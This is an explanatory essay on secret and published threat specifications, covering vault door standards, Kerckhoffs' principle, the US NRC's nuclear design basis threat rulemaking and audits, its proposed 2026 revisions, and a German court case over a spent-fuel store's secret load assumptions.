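# Secret and published specifications of the attacker a defence must withstand

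## What a threat specification is, and which parts of it can be secret

A threat specification is a written description of the attacker that a defence must withstand, including the number of people, their skill and equipment, the time they have, and how much help they get from insiders. Governments and standards bodies write them for nuclear power plants, bank vaults, airport checkpoints, body armour, ciphers, certified computer products and, more recently, the stored parameters of AI models. Anyone can buy or download some of these specifications, but others are secret by law.

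Authorities describe an attacker because nobody can give them a reliable probability of attack. A flood engineer can use records of past river levels because a river does not respond to a flood wall, but attackers adapt to defences. The rarest and worst attacks also have almost no record, so expert estimates vary widely. *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013) cites one sceptic who put the chance that a terrorist group will acquire a nuclear weapon at well under one in a million, and a Harvard professor who gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within ten years. These estimates are for different events, so they are not directly comparable, but no regulator could use either to decide how large a guard force should be.

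The authority specifies an attacker that the site's operator must be able to defeat, without considering how likely such an attack is. In the nuclear industry this specification is called a design basis threat (DBT). The idea came from reactor safety, where engineers postulated a "design basis accident" that a plant had to survive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, adopted its first DBT in the 1970s. Reactor engineers have since learned to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen, but security planners still mostly plan against a postulated attacker. Some critics hold that this puts too much weight on the most severe attack and too little on milder, more likely ones.

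The finished document is partly an assessment of the enemy and partly a budget decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the steps for states to follow in writing one. Officials collect what intelligence services, police and others know about possible adversaries. They drop those who lack the means or motive to cause serious harm, and sort the rest into types. For each type, they choose a set of capabilities that one real group could plausibly have, rather than combining the worst traits of every group on file. They have to ignore a site's existing defences. Otherwise the document could leave out attackers whom a fence already stops, and the operator could cite that omission to justify removing the fence.

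The next step is an adjustment for policy. Caution about gaps in the intelligence usually raises the assumed threat, while cost may lower it. The final number therefore combines a judgement about enemies with a judgement about what protection is worth, and a reader who sees only the number cannot separate the two.

### Threshold and margin

The parts of a threat specification are easy to see in a standard for bank vaults. ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004), an American standard also known as UL 608, rates vault doors by how long they resist common mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches, used alone or together. A Class M door resists for 15 minutes of working time, Class 1 for 30 minutes, Class 2 for an hour and Class 3 for two hours. The standard excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal bar that cuts through steel.

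A Class 2 door must withstand a burglar who has ordinary tools and torches and an hour to use them. This burglar is the threshold, the strongest attacker that the specification requires the defence to stop. The margin is the gap between the threshold and the strongest attack that a real attacker could mount. It includes burglars who own a thermal lance, and burglars with ordinary drills who have the building to themselves for a long weekend. To deal with these burglars, the bank relies on alarms, the police and ultimately its insurer rather than on the door.

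Thresholds can have several dimensions. GSA's *Door, Vault, Security*, the US government's specification for doors that protect national security information, requires a Class 5-V door to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no detectable trace, for 20 man-hours. Two people working on the door at the same time use up 10 man-minutes in five minutes. Other specifications add up points instead of minutes. For example, the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer products, uses a score called attack potential.

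Authorities usually leave the strongest attackers out of a design basis threat (DBT) on purpose. The IAEA tells each state to set a level of attacker capability above which the state, rather than the site's operator, is mainly responsible for stopping an attack, and to keep the DBT below that level. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the attack described in a DBT is typically weaker than the worst credible one, and the rest of the country's defences have to deal with the difference. Critics often care most about whether those defences could do so.

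### Four things an authority can disclose or withhold

Talk of "publishing" or "classifying" a threat specification runs together four decisions that an authority can take independently:

- **Existence.** The authority can admit, or not, that it tests the defence against a stated attacker at all.
- **General terms.** It can say what sort of attacker it has in mind, for example an armed group with help from an employee, without saying how large a group.
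- **Exact numbers.** It can give the size of the group, the weight of the explosive or the minutes of resistance.
- **Methods and site details.** It can release, or hold back, whatever would help someone carry out the attack: floor plans, patrol times, the weak spot that a test team found.

The vault industry publishes the first three, and so does the US government for the doors that protect its own secrets. NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities command, publishes an online table of resistance times of 10 minutes, 30 minutes and 20 hours for the same class of door. A bank may advertise its Class 3 vault, but it does not publish its guards' schedule.

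Nuclear authorities publish only the more general parts of a threat specification. The IAEA guide ends with a model DBT, a table with rows for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, explosives, tools, insider support and willingness to die. Each cell holds an instruction such as "Insert a number". The headings are therefore public, but the IAEA advises states to protect the completed version as sensitive information. The NRC similarly publishes its DBTs in the federal regulations but keeps the details secret. Its page *Threat Assessment* states that most of the analysis behind them is not public.

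Threat specifications also differ in whom they are kept secret from. Under one approach in the IAEA guide, the regulator gives the DBT to each operator, who works out attack scenarios and designs against them. Under another, the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and gives operators only a list of measures to install, so even the people building the defence do not know what attacker it is meant to stop.

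Most of the dispute is about the exact numbers in the specification. Few people object to an authority admitting that it has a specification, and an attacker learns little from a general description that he could not guess from a newspaper. Hardly anyone wants floor plans published. The numbers are contentious because attackers and critics can both use them to judge whether the defence is strong enough.

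### Is a threshold more like a cipher's design or its key?

People arguing over those numbers tend to quote sayings. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) compares two clichés: "there is no security through obscurity" from computing, and "loose lips sink ships" from the military.

The computing version goes back to *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article in a French military journal by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. It sets out six requirements for an army cipher, one of which is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By the system, Kerckhoffs meant its physical parts, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not the key. He argued that even without treachery by junior staff, an army has to give the tables to many people, any of whom may lose them in any engagement. He notes that in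 Napoleon's Spanish war, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". This is a rule about what to assume, so a designer who follows it can still keep the design secret, provided that the cipher's security does not depend on that secrecy.

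Kerckhoffs also argued, in effect, against a threshold of three or four hours for field ciphers. Some of his contemporaries thought a cipher need only hold that long, since orders in war soon go stale. He answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. Besides, an enemy who breaks one message can instantly read every other message in the same key.

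The threshold of a fence or a guard force resembles a cipher key in that an attacker can use it. A burglar who learns that a door is Class 1 knows that 30 minutes with a torch should be enough to get through it. But a threshold is less useful than a key, which lets its holder read the message, because the attacker still has to find the people and equipment to exceed it.

In other respects a threat specification is much more like the design. Regulators, operators, guards, contractors and test teams may all have to know it, which is the situation that worried Kerckhoffs. It is also slow to change. Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, a preface to an English reprint, think people forget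 about replacement. After a cipher key leaks, the correspondents can agree on a new one, though Kerckhoffs himself warned against counting on this through a long campaign. After a threshold leaks, the authority has to raise it, which then requires construction and hiring guards.

The IAEA guide reflects how slow this is. It suggests that a state may want to design a new plant against a stronger attacker than its current assessment supports, because upgrading a working plant later may cost more. It gives 12 to 18 months as an example of a review cycle, and a review need not change anything. The closest equivalent to changing a key is a set of extra measures, agreed in advance, that operators introduce when the alert level rises. These can take effect quickly, but would presumably be expensive to maintain for years.

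A threshold is also easier to guess than a key, because a good key is random. Officials derive a threshold from past attacks and intelligence, then adjust it towards what operators can afford. An outsider can follow much of the same reasoning, and can also watch a site and count its guards.

Appeals to Kerckhoffs are therefore less conclusive than they seem. His principle is that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows everything but the key. A cipher designer can meet this requirement because a longer key takes very little extra computation, and a long enough key puts the threshold beyond any real attacker. A site manager has to pay for every extra guard, so the threshold stays within reach of some attackers, and one who knows it knows how strong an attack the site was not designed to withstand.

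### Two claims about publication

Defenders of secrecy argue that attackers who know the threshold will bring just enough to exceed it. An attack below the threshold should fail, and whatever went into it is lost. An attack far above it wastes people and equipment, and every additional recruit is another chance for the police to hear of the plan. Attackers who don't know the threshold have to guess, so they will either bring more than they need or risk failing.

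This depends on whether the attacker believes the number, whether he can adjust his strength in small steps, which is easier with minutes of drilling than with trained gunmen, and whether the real defence fails at about the specified strength. A system built to a DBT may offer some protection beyond it. Knowing that the threshold is high might instead deter him from attacking, and formal models are designed to predict when each outcome is likely.

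An attacker may also respond to a stronger defence by switching to another target or method, which is called displacement. A burglar who reads that a vault door will hold for two hours may drill through the wall instead, which is why the standards body ASTM rates a vault by its weakest component. He may also choose another bank. Kirkham and Kuperman describe the same effect among terrorists, where stronger defences against one type of attack may make that type less likely and other types more likely. They report the objection that the DBT approach leaves out this feedback, because it takes the likelihood of each attack from history or expert opinion and treats it as fixed.

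The case for publication is that outsiders can use a published specification to catch three kinds of failure. The threshold may be too low, as when a locksmith points out that burglars in his town now carry thermal lances. A product may miss its threshold, as when a buyer has an "hour" door tested and it opens in forty minutes. Or an authority may quietly lower the threshold, which anyone can discover by comparing the old edition with the new one. Kerckhoffs relied on a version of this argument. He exposed the weaknesses of ciphers that French officers then favoured, and wrote that he did not think this made him a bad citizen, even though foreign enemies could exploit the same weaknesses.

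It is reasonable to worry that a specification could be quietly lowered, because cost is an accepted reason for assuming a weaker attacker. Kirkham and Kuperman quote two other analysts on countries that cannot afford full protection, where the threat assessment becomes "a compromise between a real threat perception and economic abilities". Such a compromise may be sensible, but if the specification is secret, people living near a site cannot tell whether it assumes a weak attacker because the threat is small or because the budget is.

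Both claims could be true of the same specification, in which case the choice depends on which effect is larger. Evidence for either is hard to find. An attack that exceeds a known threshold confirms the claim about attackers only if they knew the number and planned around it, since a strong group may exceed it without ever having heard of it. Years without an attack prove little either, because the threshold may have deterred people or sent them elsewhere, or nobody may have been interested. The improvement of a public specification supports the other claim only if somebody outside the authority found the fault by reading or testing against the published text, and the authority acted on it. Auditors and officials with access also correct secret specifications, so the faults found by outsiders should be compared with those that auditors and officials would have caught anyway.

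## US nuclear plants: a public rule with secret details

The United States publishes only part of its specification of the attacker that nuclear power plants must withstand. A public regulation, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), names the kinds of attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Secret adversary characteristics documents hold the details, such as the attackers' specific weapons and ammunition. For example, the public rule requires a plant to withstand a vehicle bomb, but the size of the bomb is secret.

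### What each part contains

NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, gave the regulation its modern wording. A plant must defend against a violent assault by well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know enough about the plant to find the equipment they need to destroy. They may have silenced automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents and help from employees, and may come by land or water, in one group or several. The plant must also withstand a vehicle or boat bomb, possibly timed to coincide with an assault, as well as sabotage by its own staff and a cyber attack.

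The NRC wrote two DBTs. One covers sabotage that would release radioactivity, and applies to power reactors and to the few fuel plants that handle large amounts of weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. The other covers theft of that material and applies only to the fuel plants. Both have the same legal requirements, but their secret guidance differs. The NRC classifies the differences, so nobody can tell from the regulation whether the agency expects thieves to be stronger than saboteurs.

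Each of the two DBTs has its own adversary characteristics document and its own regulatory guide on how to comply. A technical basis document, drawn largely from intelligence, supports them. The NRC withholds all five documents. Some of the contents are classified, and the rest are Safeguards Information, which is unclassified nuclear security information that the law bars from public release. Readers need a clearance and what the NRC considers a need to know.

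The NRC can revise the adversary characteristics documents without amending the regulation, as long as the new details stay within the regulation's wording. The regulation contains no numbers, so the NRC could apparently raise or lower the number of attackers without public notice. When an industry commenter raised this, the NRC agreed that it should document its evaluation whenever a changed threat led it to revise the documents, but it did not promise to publish the evaluation.

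### How the specification grew

In 1967, amid concern that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, federal regulators made their first decision to exclude a type of attacker, adopting a rule that private owners need not defend their plants against an "enemy of the United States". The first DBT for power plants followed in the late 1970s. Revisions have come after security incidents. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, traces the addition of a vehicle bomb to two events in 1993: the truck bombing of the World Trade Center and an incident in which someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear power plant site.

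The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to the next revision. On April 29, 2003 the NRC ordered the plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and equipment, and a larger vehicle bomb. It gave them until late October 2004 to put new security plans into effect. The plants hired guards, added barriers and checked vehicles farther from the reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, put the cost of all security improvements since the 2001 attacks at over $1.2 billion, which comes to roughly $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

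These were orders to existing licence holders, and the public had no part in drafting them. In July 2004 a citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to write into its regulations a stronger DBT that would cover the capabilities the September 11 attackers had shown. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required a public rulemaking and listed twelve factors for the NRC to consider, including large coordinated teams, suicide attacks and threats from the air and water. The NRC published a proposal in November 2005 and the final rule in March 2007.

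The final rule mostly added the general features of the 2003 orders to the regulation. Comparing the old and new wording for sabotage shows most clearly how the rule affected what the public can read.

| Feature of the attack | Old public wording | Wording from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | "several persons" | No size given; one group, several groups, individuals or a mixture |
| Weapons | "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons | "including" hand-held automatic weapons |
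| Help from inside | May include "a knowledgeable individual" | Knowledgeable inside help, with no number |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive land vehicle | In a land vehicle or a boat, possibly with an assault |
| Cyber attack | Not mentioned | Included |

The new text covers more kinds of attack than the old one but gives less detail about their strength. The old wording set a public limit on weapons and described inside help as coming from one person. The NRC removed both limits to give itself flexibility in defining the threat. It also dropped "several persons" and, from the theft DBT, "a small group", because it considered such phrases too subjective to make the rule clearer. The change probably hides little of use to an attacker, since "several" is so vague. But critics who think a plant should be ready for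 more than one disloyal employee or for heavier weapons can no longer point to the specific wording they want changed.

### "Secret rulemaking"

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. The DBT proposal drew 919 comments, most of them from individuals. Several commenters argued that the NRC was breaking the act because the basis for the rule was in documents they could not see. Others called the process secret rulemaking, arguing that the NRC was turning secret orders into a vague regulation and could then change the real requirements whenever it liked.

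Industry commenters wanted the NRC to incorporate the adversary characteristics documents into the rule by reference, so that it could not tighten the details without giving the plants a say. The plants' critics also feared that the details would change without their input, although they presumably expected the NRC to loosen them.

The NRC answered that the public text contained every requirement the plants legally had to meet. It described the secret documents as unenforceable guidance, which agencies may issue without public comment. Making the documents part of the regulation could have opened them to public disclosure. The NRC also argued that people did not need the documents in order to comment, since many had already offered views on how many attackers, how much explosive and which weapons the plants should be ready for.

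Rules and guidance are legally distinct, but it's hard to see how a plant could follow this rule without the guidance. To decide how far from a reactor to stop a truck carrying a "land vehicle bomb", an engineer needs to know the weight of the explosive, which is in the secret documents. Agencies often fill in general rules with guidance, but the public can usually read that guidance and complain about it.

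Commenters without access to the secret details still questioned the number of attackers that plants should be ready for. Several wanted protection against a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, and some asked for protection against up to two dozen attackers. The NRC replied that official sources disagreed about how to count the hijackers. A government terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI treated the attacks as a single act by four teams. The NRC said that it had analysed the size of terrorist groups across hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones, and had compared the results with known attacks on protected sites and with terrorist training manuals. GAO, which examined the 2003 revision, adds that the NRC did not think several cells like those of September 11 would necessarily all attack the same plant.

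This is a serious answer about method, and an outsider can dispute parts of it, such as the assumption about cells. But the commenters could not check whether the resulting number followed from the analysis, or whether the large attacks affected the number.

The NRC had meanwhile shown drafts of the secret documents to NEI, which had clearance and was helping plants design their defences, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which had also obtained clearance and established a need to know. It showed them to no citizen group, explaining that other interested parties do not necessarily share the need to know. The NRC said it had shared the drafts to help with planning, and that it neither received nor considered any private comments on the rule. Even so, plant owners could find out what "an adversary force" meant before commenting on the phrase, while people living near the plants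 could not.

### What outside comments changed

The NRC added "a cyber attack" to the rule after one commenter asked for it, and described this as the only change it made to the proposal because of public comments. Congress had in effect asked for the same thing by listing an assessment of cyber threats among its twelve factors. The addition had little practical effect, because the NRC had been ordering plants to deal with cyber weaknesses since February 2002 and said the new words put no extra burden on them.

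Other commenters objected to the phrase "one or more teams". A licensing board, the NRC's own hearing panel, had found this type of wording ambiguous in a 2005 case about the Catawba plant, and the commenters feared that a plant could comply by preparing for one team and ignoring the possibility of three. The NRC disagreed with the comment but rewrote the passage, saying that the revision only made its original intention clearer. The final text lists four ways in which the attackers may divide themselves, and a plant must be able to defeat all of them.

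Both changes support, on a small scale, the claim that publication brings outside correction. The commenters could find a gap in the list of attacks and a badly chosen conjunction because that text was public. But they had no way to tell whether the secret documents assumed too few attackers.

The largest dispute was over attacks from the air. The published regulation omits them, so anyone could see that plants had no duty to stop one. About 820 of the comments supported "beamhenges", lattices of steel beams and cables that would stand around a reactor and break up an airliner before it hit. The NRC did not change its position. It explained that shooting down aircraft takes military weapons, and that preventing such attacks is the job of the armed forces and airline security. It had ordered plants to prepare for the fires and damage a crash would cause, and held that these measures were enough.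 Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants had found a low likelihood that a large aircraft would both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

In Public Citizen v. NRC (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to the rule and let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leave air attacks out of the design basis threat. German courts, by contrast, annulled the licence of a nuclear fuel store in a dispute over secret threat assumptions.

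### What a private guard force can reasonably defeat

According to the NRC, the regulation's upper limit is the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. This limit depends partly on which weapons the guards may legally have. Civilian guards generally have only the weapons that civilians may own, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to require a defence that needed others. The weapons restriction doesn't determine how many guards a company should employ, since it could always hire more.

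Several commenters suspected that "reasonably" was a word for cost. That would be a legal problem, because a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not weigh economic factors when deciding what level of protection is adequate. The NRC agreed that it was bound by the ruling and denied having considered cost. The rule, it wrote, followed from its staff's threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards. It then added that decisions about implementation, "as described in the ACDs and regulatory guidance", might take into account the relative costs of different methods. (ACDs are the adversary characteristics documents.)

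The NRC's sentence can be read narrowly, since it refers to methods of meeting a requirement, and choosing the cheaper of two fences that stop the same attacker is not the same as assuming a weaker attacker. However, the details of the attacker are in the same secret documents, so an outsider cannot confirm that cost influenced the choice of fence but not the choice of attacker.

Critics also wanted the NRC to say exactly where a plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC refused, calling a fixed boundary neither possible nor desirable, and preferred that plants, police and federal agencies plan together. It also kept its DBT separate from the 1967 rule on enemies of the state. An attack can exceed what a plant must be able to defeat, whoever sends it. A stronger DBT would not automatically conflict with the 1967 rule.

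The NRC gave a further reason not to worry about the gap above the threshold. It wrote that a plant's security force, faced with an attacker beyond the force's maximum legal capabilities, would continue to respond "with a graded reduction in effectiveness". This affects the argument that attackers who know a threshold will come with slightly more. If defences weaken gradually, an attacker gains little by bringing one extra person and would need a much larger force to be confident of winning. Knowing the exact threshold would then be of limited use to him, and the case for hiding it would be weaker than if defences collapsed just above it.

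The NRC presented gradual decline as an expectation, and the notice contains no test results or calculations to support it. Gradual decline is plausible in a gunfight, where each additional attacker changes the odds somewhat. It is less plausible for a barrier, which may stop a bomb of one size and fail against a slightly bigger one, or for a site where the attackers need only one undefended route. The expectation also fits awkwardly with the NRC's secrecy about the number of attackers. A regulator sure of gradual decline would have less to fear from disclosing the number, although it might still not want to help attackers estimate the force they need.

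### What auditors with access found

GAO's March 2006 report is the best public evidence of how the secret numbers came about. GAO staff acted as cleared reviewers, outsiders who may see and judge a secret specification but must keep it confidential. They studied the April 2003 revision at the request of the chairman of a House subcommittee on national security.

The auditors compared the revised DBT with the NRC's own summaries of the threat and with the DBT that the Department of Energy uses for its nuclear weapons sites. They interviewed the NRC's threat analysts, three of the four commissioners who were in office at the time, and officials from the FBI and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. They also spoke to NEI and the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. They visited four sites, one in each NRC region, to examine in detail what the plants had done.

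GAO found the process generally logical and well defined. NRC analysts used a screening tool to decide which terrorist capabilities belonged in the DBT, then sent their recommendations to the commissioners. The final number of attackers was based partly on the analysts' study of terrorist cells around the world. But GAO found that the final list of weapons differed from the analysts' initial recommendations, and identified two points at which it had changed.

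The first change came before the analysts' recommendations reached the commissioners. The analysts showed a draft to the industry and other interested parties, then dropped certain weapons after meetings with the industry. Companies had pressed for this, arguing that some capabilities in the draft would be prohibitively expensive to defend against and that others belonged to an enemy of the United States and were therefore the government's responsibility. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts dropped the weapons because of further work on the intelligence and on what defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but it objected that the same people were assessing the threat and hearing the industry's complaints, which created the appearance that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the assessment.

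The commissioners then made their own changes, including removing two weapons that the analysts had concluded could plausibly be used against an American plant. They based these changes on a policy judgement about what a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against. GAO accepted that they were entitled to make that judgement but objected that they had no written criteria for it. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO answered that the lack of criteria made the decisions less transparent and possibly less rigorous.

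GAO gave the cost of defending against a particular capability as an example of a possible criterion. A year later, the NRC denied in the Federal Register that cost had played any part in defining the DBT. Both statements could be accurate, because the commissioners had not written down the criterion GAO described. But the industry had raised cost as a concern, some of the weapons it objected to were then dropped from the draft, and the NRC called the result reasonable without defining the word. This does not prove that cost lowered the threshold, but it supports the commenters who suspected so in 2005 and 2006 more than the published rule alone does.

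GAO recommended that the NRC stop having its threat analysts collect feedback from industry and others, and that it develop explicit criteria for the commissioners. NRC officials said they had already changed the process to further separate threat analysis from the collection of feedback.

GAO issued a classified report and a public version that left out details the NRC regarded as Safeguards Information. Readers of the public version can learn that the commissioners removed two weapons against their analysts' advice, but not which weapons. GAO also concluded that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous than the Energy Department's DBT for sabotage, but public readers can't judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

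Auditors found a weakness in the process behind a secret specification and reported it publicly without disclosing any numbers, which complicates the claim that outside correction depends on publication. But GAO's report does not establish whether the audit prompted the process change that NRC officials described. The audit took place because a subcommittee chairman asked for it, and it covered one revision, about two years after the fact. GAO reported the weapons left out of the specification as a fault in the process, so the public version does not address whether the plants should have been ready for them.

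### Mock attacks and their results

The NRC stages mock attacks, called force-on-force inspections, to check whether plants can defeat the DBT. An adversary force tries to reach and disable the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment to simulate gunfire. The NRC designs each exercise around a threat consistent with the DBT, then runs the exercise and evaluates the result. By the time of GAO's report, the NRC had gone from inspecting each site every eight years to every three.

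From late 2004 the NRC used a single trained team of mock attackers managed by Wackenhut, a company that also guarded many of the plants. Commenters on the DBT rule objected that one contractor was supplying both sides. The NRC acknowledged that this might look like a conflict of interest, but said that some of the team came from other employers, that nobody took part in an exercise at their own plant, and that NRC staff set the objectives and judged the performance.

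GAO's staff watched three of these inspections at two sites. They thought the inspections were much better than before and could expose weaknesses that a plant could then correct. At one site the guards' ability to defend against the DBT was "at best questionable". GAO also observed a lapse in protecting the attack plan, which may have helped the guards perform better. The test is meaningful only if the guards don't know the scenario in advance. The scenario is secret only until the exercise ends, and the NRC can use a new one next time, so it is much more like a cipher key than the threshold is.

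The NRC publishes little about how individual plants perform in the exercises. Congress required two reports a year, one classified and one unclassified. The NRC posts the unclassified report, which describes the industry's overall performance, on its website. In 2007 the NRC also said that the public cover letter to each plant would disclose whether an exercise there had produced any findings. A commenter had asked for an annual report card on each plant, but the NRC kept the detailed results as Safeguards Information because they could help somebody plan an attack.

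A resident can learn that inspectors found something at the local plant, but not whether it was a slow gate or a failure to protect the reactor. GAO said this kind of secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to ease concerns about security. The exercises also leave the NRC's claim of gradual decline untested, at least in public, because an exercise based on the DBT does not measure what happens against a stronger force.

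### The rule changes proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to rewrite many of the security requirements that rest on the DBT. An executive order of May 2025 had told it to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The agency estimated that the proposal would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry. Only part of the savings comes from security, because the estimate also covers changes to drug testing and to limits on working hours.

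| Requirement | Existing rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders at a reactor | At least ten | No fixed minimum; the site decides |
| Tactical response drills at reactors | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each shift member's part in a force-on-force exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Computers for Safeguards Information | Stand-alone machines only | Viewing over a network also allowed, with controls |
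| Voice calls about Safeguards Information | Only with technology the NRC has approved | Any commercial encryption that meets the federal standard |

The change to "reasonable assurance" may alter less than it seems to, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the old and new phrases are functionally equivalent and that inspectors should not apply the security rules as though the aim were zero risk. The reduction in drills is a more concrete change. The NRC argues that the plants now have mature training programmes, and each plant would still hold at least one full force-on-force exercise a year. It asked for comments on whether new reactor operators, who lack that training record, should also be allowed to hold fewer drills.

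In a news release, the NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, as saying that the existing regulations reflected the threats and technologies of the past. Outsiders cannot easily assess his claim about threats. The proposed rule would still require reactors to protect against the sabotage threat stated in 10 CFR 73.1, and its main changes for reactors concern how a plant provides that protection. If the NRC has changed the number of attackers or the size of the bomb in the secret documents, the proposal would not show it.

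Removing the minimum of ten responders would also make the public text less specific. Ten is one of the few public numbers about a plant's defences, unlike the threshold, which describes the attack. Under the proposal, each site would work out how many responders it needs to meet the DBT. It could rely partly on the police or other armed forces from outside, or wholly on them if the commissioners approved in advance. Security plans contain Safeguards Information, so the public could no longer check a site's number against a published minimum, and the NRC's inspectors would have to check it instead.

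The proposal would also loosen the handling of Safeguards Information. The NRC now thinks it has treated this information too much like classified material, because the information is unclassified and the DBT covers attackers who do not work for a state. Having to keep it on isolated computers is especially inconvenient for companies designing security into new reactors from the start. Under the new option, the files would stay on a server inside a locked container, and authorised people elsewhere could view them but not save a copy. The same people would be entitled to see the information, but it would pass through more machines and connections. The NRC judges that improvements in computer security have reduced the risk.

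The proposal would also use the secret threshold to help decide which plants are exempt from most of the physical protection rule for reactors. A plant could analyse whether its reactor has any "achievable target sets", meaning combinations of equipment and actions that the DBT attackers could defeat and so cause a release of radioactivity above set dose limits. It would be exempt if it found none without counting on guards, alarms or operators. Some new reactor designs might justify this, if they would stay safe whatever a DBT force did to them. But the result depends on what the attackers can carry and destroy, and those details are in the adversary characteristics documents, so a critic without clearance could not redo the analysis. At present a threshold that is too low may leave a plant with too few guards. Under the proposal it could also help exempt a plant from the rule's requirement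 for armed guards.

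## Germany: a fuel store's licence annulled over secret threat assumptions

In June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the higher administrative court for the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, annulled the licence for a building that stores spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear power plant, near the North Sea coast. A resident who owned a house and garden about six kilometres away had brought the lawsuit over secret threat assumptions. The Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand in January 2015.

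The Atomic Energy Act allows a fuel store only if the operator and the state ensure "the required protection" against disruptive acts by third parties. Officials describe those third parties in classified documents, not in the act. A guideline from the federal environment ministry sets out what operators must do to hold off intruders until the police arrive. A second document, the *Lastannahmen* or load assumptions, is Germany's equivalent of a design basis threat (DBT). It lists the attacks to expect and the tools attackers may bring. The ministry settles it with the state nuclear regulators and the security agencies.

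Neighbours of German nuclear sites start with less information than neighbours of American ones, because Germany kept most of its load assumptions secret, including much of what the American regulation contains. Both practices fit the IAEA's advice on confidentiality. The German authorities told the court that they withheld the documents so that attackers could not use them to optimise an attack. This reflects the concern that attackers who know the assumptions could bring just enough force to win.

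### The resident's case

The Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed the store in November 2003 for up to 80 casks and 40 years. The resident sued in February 2004. He argued that the office had underestimated two kinds of attack: terrorists crashing an airliner into the building, and intruders firing armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

The load assumptions did not include an airliner crash, even when officials revised them after September 11. The interior ministry considered such a crash improbable but could not rule it out. The office had experts assess one anyway, because it was licensing a new building. They concluded that neighbours would receive far less than 100 millisieverts in a week, the radiation dose at which German emergency planners consider evacuation. For the armour-piercing attack, the office used the load assumptions to set the number of attackers and shots.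 It also assumed that the attackers could work undisturbed inside the hall.

The resident received only redacted copies of the expert reports, from which he inferred that the office had assumed a lone attacker or a very small group, an outdated weapon and at most two hits. He thought it should have assumed at least ten trained attackers who were willing to die, and claimed that modern weapons could release up to ten thousand times more radioactivity than the office's tests had shown. The office replied that its tests in 1992 and 2005 had used a powerful weapon that attackers could realistically obtain. It would not give the details that might have settled the dispute, so the resident may have been criticising assumptions that the office never made.

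The operator argued that terrorism on this scale resembles war and is the state's responsibility, much as American regulators had said of attacks by an "enemy of the United States". It also argued that better airline security would push terrorists towards easier targets, so an attack on a German fuel store was too unlikely to plan for.

The Schleswig court rejected the resident's case in 2007. In April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that neighbours can sue over protection against attack, and that neither scenario was part of the residual risk, the small risk that everyone has to accept. A neighbour must describe a sequence of events that exposes a gap in the protection, is likely enough to matter and would do serious harm, but can't demand a particular wall or guard.

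### What the judges could and could not check

In Germany, the licensing authority, rather than the courts, decides how strong an attacker a nuclear site should withstand. Under a doctrine called the executive's functional reservation, the authority judges the risk because somebody has to take political responsibility for it. The courts check whether the authority had enough data and made sufficiently cautious assumptions. If it did, they overturn its assessment only when that assessment is arbitrary. But the law sets the standard of protection, requiring harm to be "practically excluded" and the authority to answer uncertainty with caution.

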